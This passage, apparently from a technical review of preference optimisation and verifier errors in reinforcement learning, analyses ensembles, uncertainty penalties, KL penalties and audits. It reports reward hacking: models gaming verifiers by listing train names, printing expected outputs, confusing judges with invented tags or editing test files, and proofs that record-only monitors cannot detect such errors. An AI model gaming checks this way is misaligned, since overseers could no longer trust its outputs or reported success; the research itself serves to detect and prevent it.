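The ensemble had an unusual advantage because its designers knew which bias to vary. Policies trained on data that favored short summaries often followed the reward models with the opposite bias. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward model's training gave no gain. The benefit was also small on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the researchers added no bias. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble's policy beat the fine-tuned starting model in 65.8 percent of comparisons, compared with 65.6 percent for a single distilled reward model and 64.2 percent for DPO. These results are stronger evidence for distillation than for ensembles. The researchers also chose the checkpoints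 using validation data, so the results don't show whether either method prevents a decline late in training.

### Penalizing uncertain pairs

Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, subtract each response's reward uncertainty $u$ in the RLHF objective and derive the matching DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{add}}=-\mathbb{E}\,[\log\sigma(\beta m+u_w-u_l)]$$

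When the reward for the preferred response is more uncertain than the reward for the rejected one, the penalty weakens the gradient that widens the margin. With $u_w=1.5$ and $u_l=0.5$, the slope at a margin of zero is about 0.27β instead of 0.5β. But equal uncertainties cancel, however large they are, so the penalty has no effect on a pair whose rewards are both highly uncertain to the same degree.

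To avoid this, their main method multiplies each implicit reward $\hat r$ by a factor that grows with its uncertainty:

$$L_{\text{mult}}=-\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log\sigma\big(e^{u_w/\tau}\,\hat r_w-e^{u_l/\tau}\,\hat r_l\big)\big]$$

This penalty weakens the updates on uncertain pairs, as Houliston and colleagues describe, but only once the policy has learned the label. If both responses have uncertainty $u$, the loss is ordinary DPO with β multiplied by $e^{u/\tau}$. When that multiplier is 2, the policy needs only half the margin to predict the label with a given confidence. The initial gradient also doubles, and the gradient is at least twice as large whenever the policy disagrees with the label. If the uncertain labels are often wrong, a developer would want weaker updates on them early in training, not stronger ones.

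The experiments tested both losses on GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), using about 161,000 training pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Five GPT-2 reward models provided the uncertainty estimates and also scored the trained policies. The table shows average scores at the 30 percent penalty strength, with standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02.

| Policy | 500 test prompts | 50 prompts with the most uncertain dataset responses |
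|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | −0.026 | −0.253 |
| DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
| Additive penalty | 0.021 | −0.292 |
| Multiplicative penalty | 0.099 | −0.083 |

The multiplicative penalty has the best scores, but some of its advantage may come from a higher effective β. At this penalty strength, it multiplies β by about 1.3 for a response of average uncertainty, which raises the baseline's 0.6 to about 0.78. The search for the DPO baseline's settings included β values of 0.6 and 1 but none in between.

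A more serious problem is that the experiment scored policies with the same ensemble whose uncertainties were used to train them, so it has no independent estimate of true reward. In one published example, a policy trained with a weak additive penalty was asked which herbs could cure cancer and gave a list that included "Lampshade". The ensemble scored this answer 3.1 and the dataset's preferred answer, which warned against treating cancer with herbs, 0.6. The reported uncertainties were nearly equal, at 0.27 and 0.25, so disagreement within the ensemble would not have flagged the bad answer.

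Later methods change a pair's weight instead of, or as well as, its margin. *TUR-DPO* (2026) subtracts an uncertainty term from the margin and also weights each pair's loss. *SP^2DPO* (2026) suggests multiplying a pair's strength by $e^{-\lambda u}$ or $1/(1+\lambda u)$ when annotators' ratings vary, but this is an optional safeguard that was not thoroughly evaluated. Down-weighting alone slows training on a pair but does not limit its margin.

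Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use uncertainty to set the target margin for each preference pair in *LatentCP-DPO*. They train a pilot policy and use held-out labels to decide which preference outcomes are plausible for each new pair. If both outcomes are plausible, the target margin is zero. If only one is plausible, the target is the margin at which the policy predicts that outcome with probability $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ depends on the chosen error rates. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and β = 0.1, this margin is 22 nats, the same as for smoothed labels.

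Liu and colleagues compared their method with DPO on Qwen3-8B, using rankings of six responses per prompt. Their method ordered 66.6 percent of held-out pairs correctly, against 66.5 percent for DPO, and its sets of plausible rankings were 2.8 percent smaller on average. Both results measure how well a policy ranks existing responses. Rafailov and colleagues had found no clear relationship between ranking accuracy and the quality of what a policy generates.

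Even perfect estimates of label uncertainty would not solve the coverage problem. In the earlier three-response example, lowering the weight of the two contradictory labels wouldn't stop probability from moving to the unlabeled $y_3$, because neither label contains information about $y_3$.

### Filtering and relabeling by agreement

Developers can also use disagreement before training to drop or relabel contested pairs. Suppose five labelers each choose the better response 80 percent of the time, independently. All five agree on about a third of pairs, and only 0.1 percent of those unanimous labels are wrong. When they split three to two, the majority is wrong 20 percent of the time, the same error rate as a single labeler. Keeping only unanimous pairs therefore removes nearly all the errors in this example, but it discards about two thirds of the data. If the labelers all favor padded responses,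 their errors are no longer independent, and unanimity is much weaker evidence that a label is correct.

Filtering out contested pairs leaves DPO with only unanimous ones, and its loss on those is minimized by an infinite margin. Developers who filter this way should consider IPO or smoothed labels. They could instead keep the contested pairs and train on the share of votes, which gives those pairs a finite target.

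Vote shares require more than one label per pair, which many datasets lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets with several labels per pair, including HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, but trains reward models rather than DPO policies.

Agreement between reward models is a less reliable substitute, but it requires fewer resources. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained on the same data disagreed about the same responses, which is a reason not to let a single model relabel a dataset. However, the ten models together had only 20,480 trainable parameters and shared almost everything else, so they could also agree on the same error.

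Some evidence also counts against using ensemble disagreement to select data. Afrin and Shihab cite Gleave and Irving's finding that choosing pairs to label by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. But Gleave and Irving trained reward models and selected pairs to label, not to discard, so their finding doesn't settle whether disagreement can help select data for DPO.

Filtered DPO, a 2024 method that Houliston and colleagues describe, generates a response from the policy and discards the preference pair if a reward model scores this response above the preferred one. This removes pairs whose preferred response is worse than what the policy can already produce. The method uses the new response's score only to decide whether to keep the existing pair, so a bad new response gets no penalty.

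### Combining several policies at generation

An ensemble can affect unlabeled responses if its members are policies. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, which splits the preference data into separate parts and trains a policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. PEPO then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any member gives it, after correcting for differences between members on each prompt.

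Suppose one policy gives a concise response 50 percent, a padded one 10 percent and an unlabeled one 40 percent, while another policy gives them 50, 45 and 5 percent. Leaving out the correction, taking the lower probability for each response gives 50, 10 and 5 percent, which normalize to about 77, 15 and 8 percent. The unlabeled response therefore drops from 40 percent under the first policy to about 8 percent. If both policies had given it 40 percent, taking the minimum would not have suppressed it.

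To sample from this combination exactly, the developer draws a response from one policy and accepts it with probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's probability. In the example, 65 percent of draws are accepted. More draws are rejected when the policies disagree more, so Barla and colleagues used a faster token-by-token approximation in their larger experiments.

The PEPO experiments used UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a range of other models, for training and measured win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0. PEPO used three policies for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. DPO's win rate rose over the first few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and then leveled off. At each method's best epoch, the win rates on Llama were 76.1 percent for PEPO, 70.7 percent for χPO and 69.7 percent for DPO with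 a supervised loss. On Mistral 7B, they were 87.2 percent for PEPO, 82.8 percent for χPO and 72.4 percent for DPO with a supervised loss.

This is the most direct evidence that an ensemble can reduce overoptimization in offline preference training. The AlpacaEval judge is separate from the ensemble, but a language model also produced UltraFeedback's labels, and its preferences may overlap with the judge's. Part of the flatter curve may arise because each member trains on only a half or a third of the data, so with the same batch size it makes fewer updates per epoch than DPO does. Barla and colleagues' guarantee covers only finite lists of prompts and responses, and the data it requires grow with the square of the number of possible responses, which makes it impractical for language.

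PEPO also has practical drawbacks. Every ensemble member must run during generation. The method produces a sampling procedure rather than a single set of weights, so developers can't use the result as the starting point for another stage of training.

### Scoring fresh responses in repeated rounds

In iterative preference training, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a scorer ranks them, and the developer trains on the resulting pairs before starting another round. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) classifies this as on-policy training. The scorer now rates the kinds of responses the policy produces, so developers can use RLHF's ensemble formulas almost unchanged. In the earlier example of five reward models, switching from the mean to the worst-case score would reverse the label.

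DPO loses some of the information in an uncertainty penalty because it uses only the order of the two scores. If the penalty cuts a response's lead from 3 points to 0.1, the label stays the same and DPO trains on the pair exactly as before. Distillation fits the score gap itself, so its target would fall from 30 nats to 1 at β = 0.1. Developers who want the size of the penalty to matter should therefore train on the penalized score gap instead of a label.

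Each round is also a short offline run. The policy can move away from its latest samples before anyone scores new ones, so long rounds bring back the coverage problem. Sampling more often reduces this problem but requires more generation.

The evidence for using ensembles in direct preference training comes mostly from RLHF. Coste and colleagues found that cautious ensemble scores reduced overoptimization. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that an uncertainty penalty eliminated overoptimization in a summarization task, as measured by a gold reward model, where the ensemble mean had not. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that work on repeated data collection for DPO has focused on sample efficiency. It is reasonable to expect the RLHF results to carry over, but they don't show how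 large the benefit would be or how many rounds it would last.

New responses don't help if the scorer keeps making the same mistakes. The survey describes this problem in self-rewarding models, which judge their own responses and end up reward hacking if their judgment stops improving. An ensemble whose members share an error can fail in the same way. Having people label a sample of each round's responses can reveal such errors and provide data for retraining the scorers.

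## Finding and correcting a verifier's errors

Ensembles of reward models reduce random errors, but a unit test that passes a wrong program once will pass it every time, so rerunning the test can't reveal the mistake. Disagreement that could reveal it has to come from checks that developers write differently, such as two test suites for the same task.

A verifier's errors lead to overoptimization when it accepts wrong responses. Some methods proposed for unreliable verifiers mainly address the rejection of correct responses, which mostly slows learning.

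### Combining several test suites

The ensemble formulas from RLHF simplify when every suite gives a program 1 or 0. The worst-case score is 1 only if the program passes all the suites. An uncertainty penalty can give the same result. When two suites disagree, their mean is 0.5 and their variance is 0.25, so a penalty weight of $\gamma=2$ reduces the reward to zero. The plain mean is riskier because it gives half credit to a program that exploits one suite and fails the other.

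Suppose two test suites each pass 10 percent of wrong programs. If their errors are independent, only 1 percent of wrong programs pass both. Now suppose neither suite tests an empty input, and 4 percent of wrong programs fail only on empty inputs. Both suites pass all of those. Each suite also passes another 6 percent of wrong programs, which is one in 16 of the remaining 96 percent. If those errors are independent, about 0.4 percent of wrong programs pass both suites this way, bringing the total to about 4.4 percent.

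Adding more suites can't bring this below 4 percent. If the suites sometimes reject correct programs, adding more also increases the share of correct programs rejected. The last column of the table assumes that each suite independently rejects 5 percent of correct programs.

| Suites a program must pass | Wrong programs passed, independent errors | Wrong programs passed, shared omission | Correct programs passed |
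|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 95% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.4% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.02% | 86% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 4.00% | 77% |

In this example, adding a second test suite helps, but adding a fifth does more harm than good. Developers would gain more from a test for empty inputs.

These percentages describe a fixed collection of wrong programs. Training changes what the policy writes, so a kind of error that makes up 4 percent of wrong programs at the start can become much more common later.

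### When accepted errors spread

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) divides responses into correct responses, errors the verifier accepts, and responses it rejects. If the policy produces the first two with probabilities $p_G$ and $p_H$, its average reward is $p=p_G+p_H$. A policy that is correct 60 percent of the time and gives accepted errors 20 percent of the time therefore earns the same reward as one with these figures reversed.

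Let $q=p_H/p$ be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Suppose acceptance rises from 80 to 90 percent. If $q$ stays at 25 percent, correct responses rise from 60 to 67.5 percent. If $q$ rises to 40 percent, they fall to 54 percent. In general, correctness falls while reward rises when the loss from a growing $q$ outweighs the gain from higher acceptance:

$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p$$

The dots indicate rates of change during training. Moya and colleagues analyze what makes $q$ grow by following the exact gradient of the reward in very small steps. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log probabilities of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Each one is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises that group's probability fastest. The share of accepted errors grows exactly when

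$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\|s_H-s_G\|^2>0$$

The first term, leakage, is positive when the changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct responses. The second term, called hack bias, exists because accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share. It is never negative, and with the gradients held fixed it grows with $q$, so accepted errors can reinforce their own growth.

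Leakage could arise in coding if most rejected programs are genuine attempts with bugs, while most incorrect programs the verifier accepts just print the expected outputs. Correct programs resemble the buggy attempts more than the output-printing programs do, so training the policy away from buggy attempts may then move it toward printing outputs.

Moya and colleagues tested the condition on small artificial policies whose probabilities they could compute exactly. The verifier initially accepted two thirds of responses. Leakage started at −1, and hack bias started at four times $q$, the share of accepted responses that were wrong. When $q$ was 10 percent, leakage and hack bias summed to −0.6, and correctness rose along with reward. At 30 percent the sum was 0.2, and correctness rose at first and then fell. At 50 percent the sum was 1, and correctness fell from the start.

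They then kept the initial share at 30 percent and changed only the features of the rejected responses. Correctness began to fall early in training when this change made leakage +1, but kept rising when it made leakage −3. The verifier's error rate alone therefore doesn't determine whether training goes wrong.

### What the training record can't reveal

Calculating hack bias and leakage requires knowing which accepted responses are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to identify them from the training record alone, even though the record contains every prompt, response, verdict, probability and gradient.

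The proof compares a case where every accepted response is correct with one where some are wrong. Training uses only the verdicts, so with the same random choices it produces the same record in both cases. A monitor that uses only the record therefore raises an alarm equally often in both. Even knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't reveal which ones, because the record would be the same if the correct responses and the accepted errors were swapped.

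The same exchange limits attempts to correct training. Suppose the verifier accepts two answers, A and B, and only one is right. Making B less likely without making A less likely helps if B is wrong, but if A is wrong, it makes the correct answer less likely and leaves the error in place. No controller that relies only on the record can therefore guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses.

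KL penalties can't provide this guarantee either, because they depend only on the policy and the reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues' gradient penalty can't provide it because it depends on the policy and the verifier's reward. Moya and colleagues tested the gradient penalty by evaluating the same training run twice, swapping which responses counted as correct and which as accepted errors. At the strongest setting, on average fewer than a quarter of the recorded updates reduced accepted errors without reducing correct responses under one labeling, and none did under the other.

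These results assume that the verifier is fixed, returns either pass or fail, and never rejects a correct response. The last assumption matters little for the impossibility results, because the truths used in their proofs would still be possible if the verifier could also reject correct responses.

The more important assumption is that any ground truth consistent with the verdicts is possible, however implausible. The record includes the responses, and a developer who reads a program that only prints the expected outputs knows that it is wrong. Understanding the task rules out some of the ground truths that the proof allows. A monitor can therefore work well on a particular task without contradicting the theorems, provided it has information about correctness that the verifier doesn't supply. A second test suite provides such information when it rejects a program that the first passed, but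 not when both pass a wrong program.

### A second check based on the task

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used knowledge of the task to build a second check. In each task, the model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must give a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car." The usual verifier checks only whether the rule labels the listed trains correctly, so it also accepts a response that lists the eastbound trains by name.

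The second check renames all the trains and cars but keeps their attributes, such as color. A general rule still gives the right labels, while a list of the old names fails. Anyone can run this check on a model's answers without access to its weights or reasoning.

Helff and colleagues gave several models 1,000 tasks each and counted the answers that passed the usual check but failed after renaming. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave 4, GPT-5 mini gave more than 80 at its highest reasoning effort, and GPT-5 nano gave 368. Models without verifiable-reward training gave none. Some of the answers that failed named individual cars instead of trains, which made the list look like a rule.

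Helff and colleagues conclude that this training causes the behavior, but the comparison between models is weak evidence. They had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two models from the open Olmo 3 family also gave no such answers despite verifiable-reward training. A comparison within that family is more informative, because Olmo 3.1 had the same setup as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 but longer reinforcement learning. Olmo 3.1 gave 13 such answers, while Olmo 3 gave none.

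Helff and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the usual check as its reward and the other with the renaming check. With the usual check as the reward, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. The usual score then kept rising while the renaming score leveled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

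The renaming check corrects only errors that depend on names. A response that listed the exact combination of car colors on each eastbound train would pass the check if no westbound train had the same combination, even though it isn't the rule the task asks for. The check also requires responses that apply beyond the given examples, such as rules or programs. A single number given as the answer to a math problem can't be tested on a renamed version.

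### Auditing some of the accepted responses

When developers don't know a property that separates correct responses from accepted errors, they can check some accepted responses directly. Moya and colleagues call this an audit and use the results to correct training. Let $g$ be the gradient of the verifier's reward and $h$ the gradient of the probability of accepted errors, estimated from audits. Their projected audit correction changes the policy's parameters in the direction

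$$g-\lambda\left(h-\frac{h\cdot g}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The expression in brackets is the part of $h$ that has no immediate effect on the verifier's acceptance rate. Acceptance therefore rises as fast as it would without the correction, and any probability that the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct responses.

Suppose a policy has one correct response, one accepted error and one rejected response, each with probability one third and its own adjustable score. In that order, the gradients are $g=(\tfrac19,\tfrac19,-\tfrac29)$ and $h=(-\tfrac19,\tfrac29,-\tfrac19)$. Subtracting $h$ alone would raise the rejected response's score as well as the correct one's. The expression in brackets is $(-\tfrac16,\tfrac16,0)$, so subtracting it raises the correct response's score, lowers the accepted error's by the same amount and leaves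 the rejected response's unchanged. The verifier's reward still pushes the accepted error's score up, so the full update lowers that score only when $\lambda$ is above two thirds.

Auditors can check a random sample of accepted responses. If they check a quarter, the method counts each error they find four times to make up for the errors they miss. Only withdrawing the reward from the errors they find would be weaker, because an accepted error would still earn 0.75 points on average.

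The estimate of $h$ is right on average if the audits are accurate and every accepted response has a known chance of being selected for audit. But with few audits, the large weights make the estimate noisy, and a single update can increase accepted errors.

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the verifier accepted a wrong answer if the model copied the hint. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30 percent correct responses, 30 percent wrong responses that the verifier accepted and 40 percent responses that it rejected. They then trained the model with GRPO for 20 rounds.

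With GRPO alone, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. With the correction, 97.2 percent were correct when every accepted response was audited, and 95.2 percent when one quarter of them were.

The improvement is very large, but the test conditions favor the method. The accepted errors were common from the start, all came from the same omission, and could be identified perfectly by a program. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses would be expensive if it required experts, since a run with 100,000 accepted responses would need 25,000 audits. Auditors who overlooked the same cases as the verifier would also mark those errors as correct, so the correction would not address them.

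### Correcting for random errors

A cheaper approach uses only the verifier's error rates. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, assume that the verifier accepts each wrong response with probability $\rho_0$ and rejects each correct one with probability $\rho_1$, whatever the response contains. If $R$ is the verdict, 1 or 0, their first method replaces it with

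$$\hat R=\frac{R-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

If the verifier passes wrong responses at a rate of $\rho_0=0.1$ and fails correct ones at a rate of $\rho_1=0.2$, the corrected reward is about 1.29 for a response that passes and −0.14 for one that fails. Correct responses, which pass 80 percent of the time, then average exactly 1, and wrong ones average 0.

These averages are correct only if the errors are random. Every response that passes gets 1.29, whether or not it is correct, so a policy that finds a wrong answer the verifier always accepts will get that reward every time. Cai and colleagues cite evidence that language-model verifiers can make systematic errors. In one study, an opening phrase about solving the problem step by step, which a policy can easily learn to add, led verifiers to accept between 35 and 66.8 percent of wrong answers.

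Random errors also do less harm even before they are corrected. Under this noise model, correct responses still receive higher rewards on average than wrong ones, so the average policy gradient points in the right direction but is too small. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) cites an experiment by Plesner and colleagues in which verifier noise of up to 20 percent left validation reward within one point of the level reached with clean rewards.

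GRPO's group normalization would cancel the correction, because corrected rewards of 1.29 and −0.14 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards directly as advantages.

Their second method needs only the false-rejection rate. It weights passing responses by $\rho_1$ and failing responses by $\rho_1-1$, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in this example. These weights equal the original verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) minus 0.8. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average direction of a basic policy gradient, so some of the method's benefit may come from replacing GRPO's normalization.

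Cai and colleagues tested the second method with a rule-based math checker. They estimated the checker's false-rejection rate by having a small language model, TinyV, review some of the answers it rejected. The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks. In the "reviews" column, TinyV's decisions changed the rewards directly, without the correction.

| Policy | Before training | Checker alone | Checker with reviews | Reviews and correction |
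|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The correction added a modest but consistent 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone. False rejections can be common. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of one math dataset in which more than 38 percent of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. But the experiment assumed that every answer the checker accepted was correct, so its results don't cover wrong answers that were accepted.

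In another experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the simulated verifier accepted 20 percent of wrong answers and rejected 5 or 45 percent of correct ones, depending on their format. Training on these verdicts reduced average accuracy from 20.3 to 17.6 percent, while the second method raised it to 31.9 percent. However, no type of wrong answer was more likely to pass than any other, so the policy could not learn a general trick for getting wrong answers accepted. The second method is therefore reasonable for a verifier that rejects too many correct answers, but it shouldn't replace a search for exploitable errors.

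### Which accepted errors to fix first

Developers rarely have time to fix every error in a verifier, and counting the errors is a poor way to tell which ones matter. Li and colleagues tested whether it matters if a verifier accepts the same wrong answer on many prompts. They trained a tiny transformer, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. In one version the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, and in another it was the same for all 64.

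Before training, about 13 percent of accepted responses were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5 percent when the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem. When it accepted the same wrong answer for every problem, the share after training averaged 16 percent and ranged from 2 to 56 percent across ten runs. Accuracy was 97 percent in the first case and 84 percent in the second. The contrast was clearer with GRPO, which lowered the share of wrong responses among those accepted by 10 points in the first case and raised it by 66 points in the second.

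The difference arises because all problems share model weights. If the verifier wrongly accepts 17 on one problem, training on that problem tends to make 17 more likely on other problems too. Training on problems where the verifier rejects 17 has the opposite effect. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems where the verifier accepted the same wrong answer no longer mattered.

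The policy's own habits matter as well. Under simplifying assumptions, Li and colleagues show that the influence of other problems favors a wrong answer when enough of the policy's tendency to give it falls on problems that accept it. The required share is roughly the policy's current pass rate, so training can favor an error early on and suppress it later. (At the exact optimum of a KL-regularized objective, the balance between correct and wrong accepted responses would stay as it was in the reference policy.)

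The next experiment compared two repairs to a verifier that accepted two wrong answers to each problem, one common to all the problems and one specific to each. One repair removed the common answer and the other removed the specific ones, so each eliminated 64 accepted errors. Removing the common answer led to 98.7 percent accuracy, compared with 90.9 percent for removing the specific ones. Tripling the learning rate widened the gap from 8 to 38 points. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 after either repair, so the difference in accuracy could not be detected from the reward.

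Li and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may disagree about whether training amplifies accepted errors because some errors were specific to one task and others worked across tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered comparison of weak and strengthened test suites that they cite, suggests that the wrong programs a trained model produced were ones it already produced before training. Those errors were specific to individual tasks. Training did amplify the errors in a study by Khalifa and colleagues, where the policy could edit the test file, which works on every task. The explanation remains a hypothesis because nobody has measured how much the errors overlap across tasks in those experiments. The multiplication results also come from a very small model with deliberately planted errors, and at the highest learning rates even the problem-specific errors grew.

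Developers can look for errors of this kind before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, or giving it many unusual inputs to find wrong responses that it accepts. It describes code verifiers that run only the visible tests or treat printed output as evidence of a correct program. If every task uses the same grading script, one such flaw can let the same trick pass on all of them. Developers should also sample the starting policy's responses to many prompts and check for wrong ones that the verifier accepts. They should first fix the verifier errors that these responses reveal across many tasks.

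## Keeping, weakening or dropping the KL penalty with verifiers and AI judges

A KL penalty can't make up for a faulty verifier. If the verifier only passes or fails responses, the penalty holds back both correct responses and incorrect responses that pass, and at the exact optimum it doesn't affect the ratio between them. The penalty can help with AI judges because they usually give graded scores, which can rank an exploit above a correct response. Developers also use KL penalties to keep training stable, preserve varied solutions and limit forgetting, and those uses matter even when the reward is accurate.

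### Why the penalty can't separate accepted responses

The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, every accepted response gets the same factor. Let $p_G$ and $p_H$ now be the reference policy's probabilities of correct responses and accepted errors. Then

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{correct})}{\pi^*(\text{accepted error})}=\frac{p_G\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_H\,e^{1/\beta}}=\frac{p_G}{p_H}$$

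Suppose 30 percent of the reference policy's responses are correct, 3 percent are wrong but accepted, and 67 percent are rejected. With β = 1, the optimal policy changes these shares to about 52, 5.2 and 43 percent. With β = 0.1, they are about 91, 9.1 and 0 percent. One in 11 accepted responses is wrong before training and at every value of β.

Lowering β to 0.1 therefore triples both the accepted errors and the correct responses. A stronger penalty prevents some errors, but it also prevents ten times as many correct responses. This assumes the verifier accepts every correct response. If it rejects some, those lose probability along with the wrong ones, and lowering β can reduce accuracy.

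A limit on KL divergence isn't much use either. Moving all the probability to accepted responses, while keeping their relative probabilities the same, takes $\ln(1/0.33)\approx 1.1$ nats. Moving it all to accepted errors takes $\ln(1/0.03)\approx 3.5$ nats. Policies in the summarization experiments reached KL divergences of tens of nats, so a limit based on those experiments would allow either outcome.

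GRPO complicates the choice of β because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. If one of four responses passes, its advantage is 2.3 higher than the others', so a β of 0.1 has the same effect as a β of 0.043 on the raw reward. But two passing responses get the same advantage, so the penalty still doesn't distinguish between them.

The derivation describes the exact optimum, which real training may never reach. During training, accepted errors can become more or less likely relative to correct responses because all the prompts share the same weights. A KL penalty may affect this in a particular run, but Moya and colleagues' proof about controllers shows that it can't be guaranteed to help.

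### When an exploit outscores a correct response

Now suppose an AI judge gives correct responses 1 point, an exploit 1.5 points and everything else 0, with the same reference probabilities as before. With β = 1, the optimal policy is correct 50 percent of the time and uses the exploit 8 percent of the time. With β = 0.4, it is correct 65 percent of the time and uses the exploit 23 percent of the time, and with β = 0.1, it is correct 6 percent of the time and uses the exploit 94 percent of the time. Accuracy rises and then collapses as the penalty weakens, much as in RLHF.

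Rule-based rewards can have the same problem if they add points for format. In math experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, a response could earn up to 3 points for its format and only 2 for a correct answer. A well-formatted wrong answer could therefore outscore a badly formatted correct one, even though the rule checked both answers correctly.

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In some runs, a rule checked the final answer. In others, a judge model with 1.5 billion parameters saw the known answer and scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the scores to a range of 0 to 2. Both versions also gave points for format. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

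| Regularization | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | AI judge, 0.5B | AI judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger model's. With the judge, the penalty kept the larger model's score from collapsing to 1.9 percent. The smaller model gained 3.5 points, which is too little to distinguish from the variation between its three runs. Training with the judge and the penalty still produced a much worse 1.5-billion-parameter model than training with the rule and no penalty.

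These runs probably don't show the KL penalty at its best. The researchers used a β of 0.05 throughout without tuning it. They tried two learning rates for gradient regularization and for the unregularized runs, but don't mention doing so for the KL runs.

The KL penalty's effect on the optimal policy can't explain the 8-point loss. At β = 0.05, the 2-point reward for a correct answer multiplies its odds by $e^{40}$, so the penalty barely restricts the policy. One step on the judge's scale is worth half a point and multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the optimal policy would also exploit the judge freely. The penalty more likely worked by slowing training, which hurt when the reward was accurate but helped when the judge was about to fail. If so, a longer run with the judge might still have collapsed. Regardless, a policy can exploit some of a judge's blind spots even with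 a KL penalty.

### Gradient regularization as an alternative

Gradient regularization did best in all four columns of the table. At each update, the algorithm computes the policy gradient, moves the weights slightly along it and recomputes the gradient on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows how quickly the slope is changing, and the update uses it to favor flatter regions. In one setup, this lengthened a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

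Without regularization, the 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient norm rose as this began, so it could serve as a warning sign that takes little compute to track. With gradient regularization, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge produced about the same accuracy as a 4-billion-parameter judge without it.

Gradient regularization also helped on MATH, a harder set of problems, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 57.6 percent accuracy, compared with 54.8 percent with plain GRPO. On the hardest fifth of the questions, accuracy fell from 15.2 to 14.3 percent between steps 250 and 1,000 with plain GRPO, but rose from 15.4 to 16.2 percent with gradient regularization. Ackermann and colleagues describe the decline as a form of reward hacking, in which the policy concentrates on easy questions. It could also be ordinary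 overfitting, and they did not run a KL penalty on MATH for comparison.

The method may not avoid a broad exploit, and a low gradient norm would then be falsely reassuring. The theory behind the method also assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards, which is doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make an answer wrong. Developers should therefore test the method against an independent measure of true reward, as they would any other setting.

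For comparison, the same researchers also tested ordinary RLHF on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, this time tuning the strength of each method. The table gives win rates against reference responses.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
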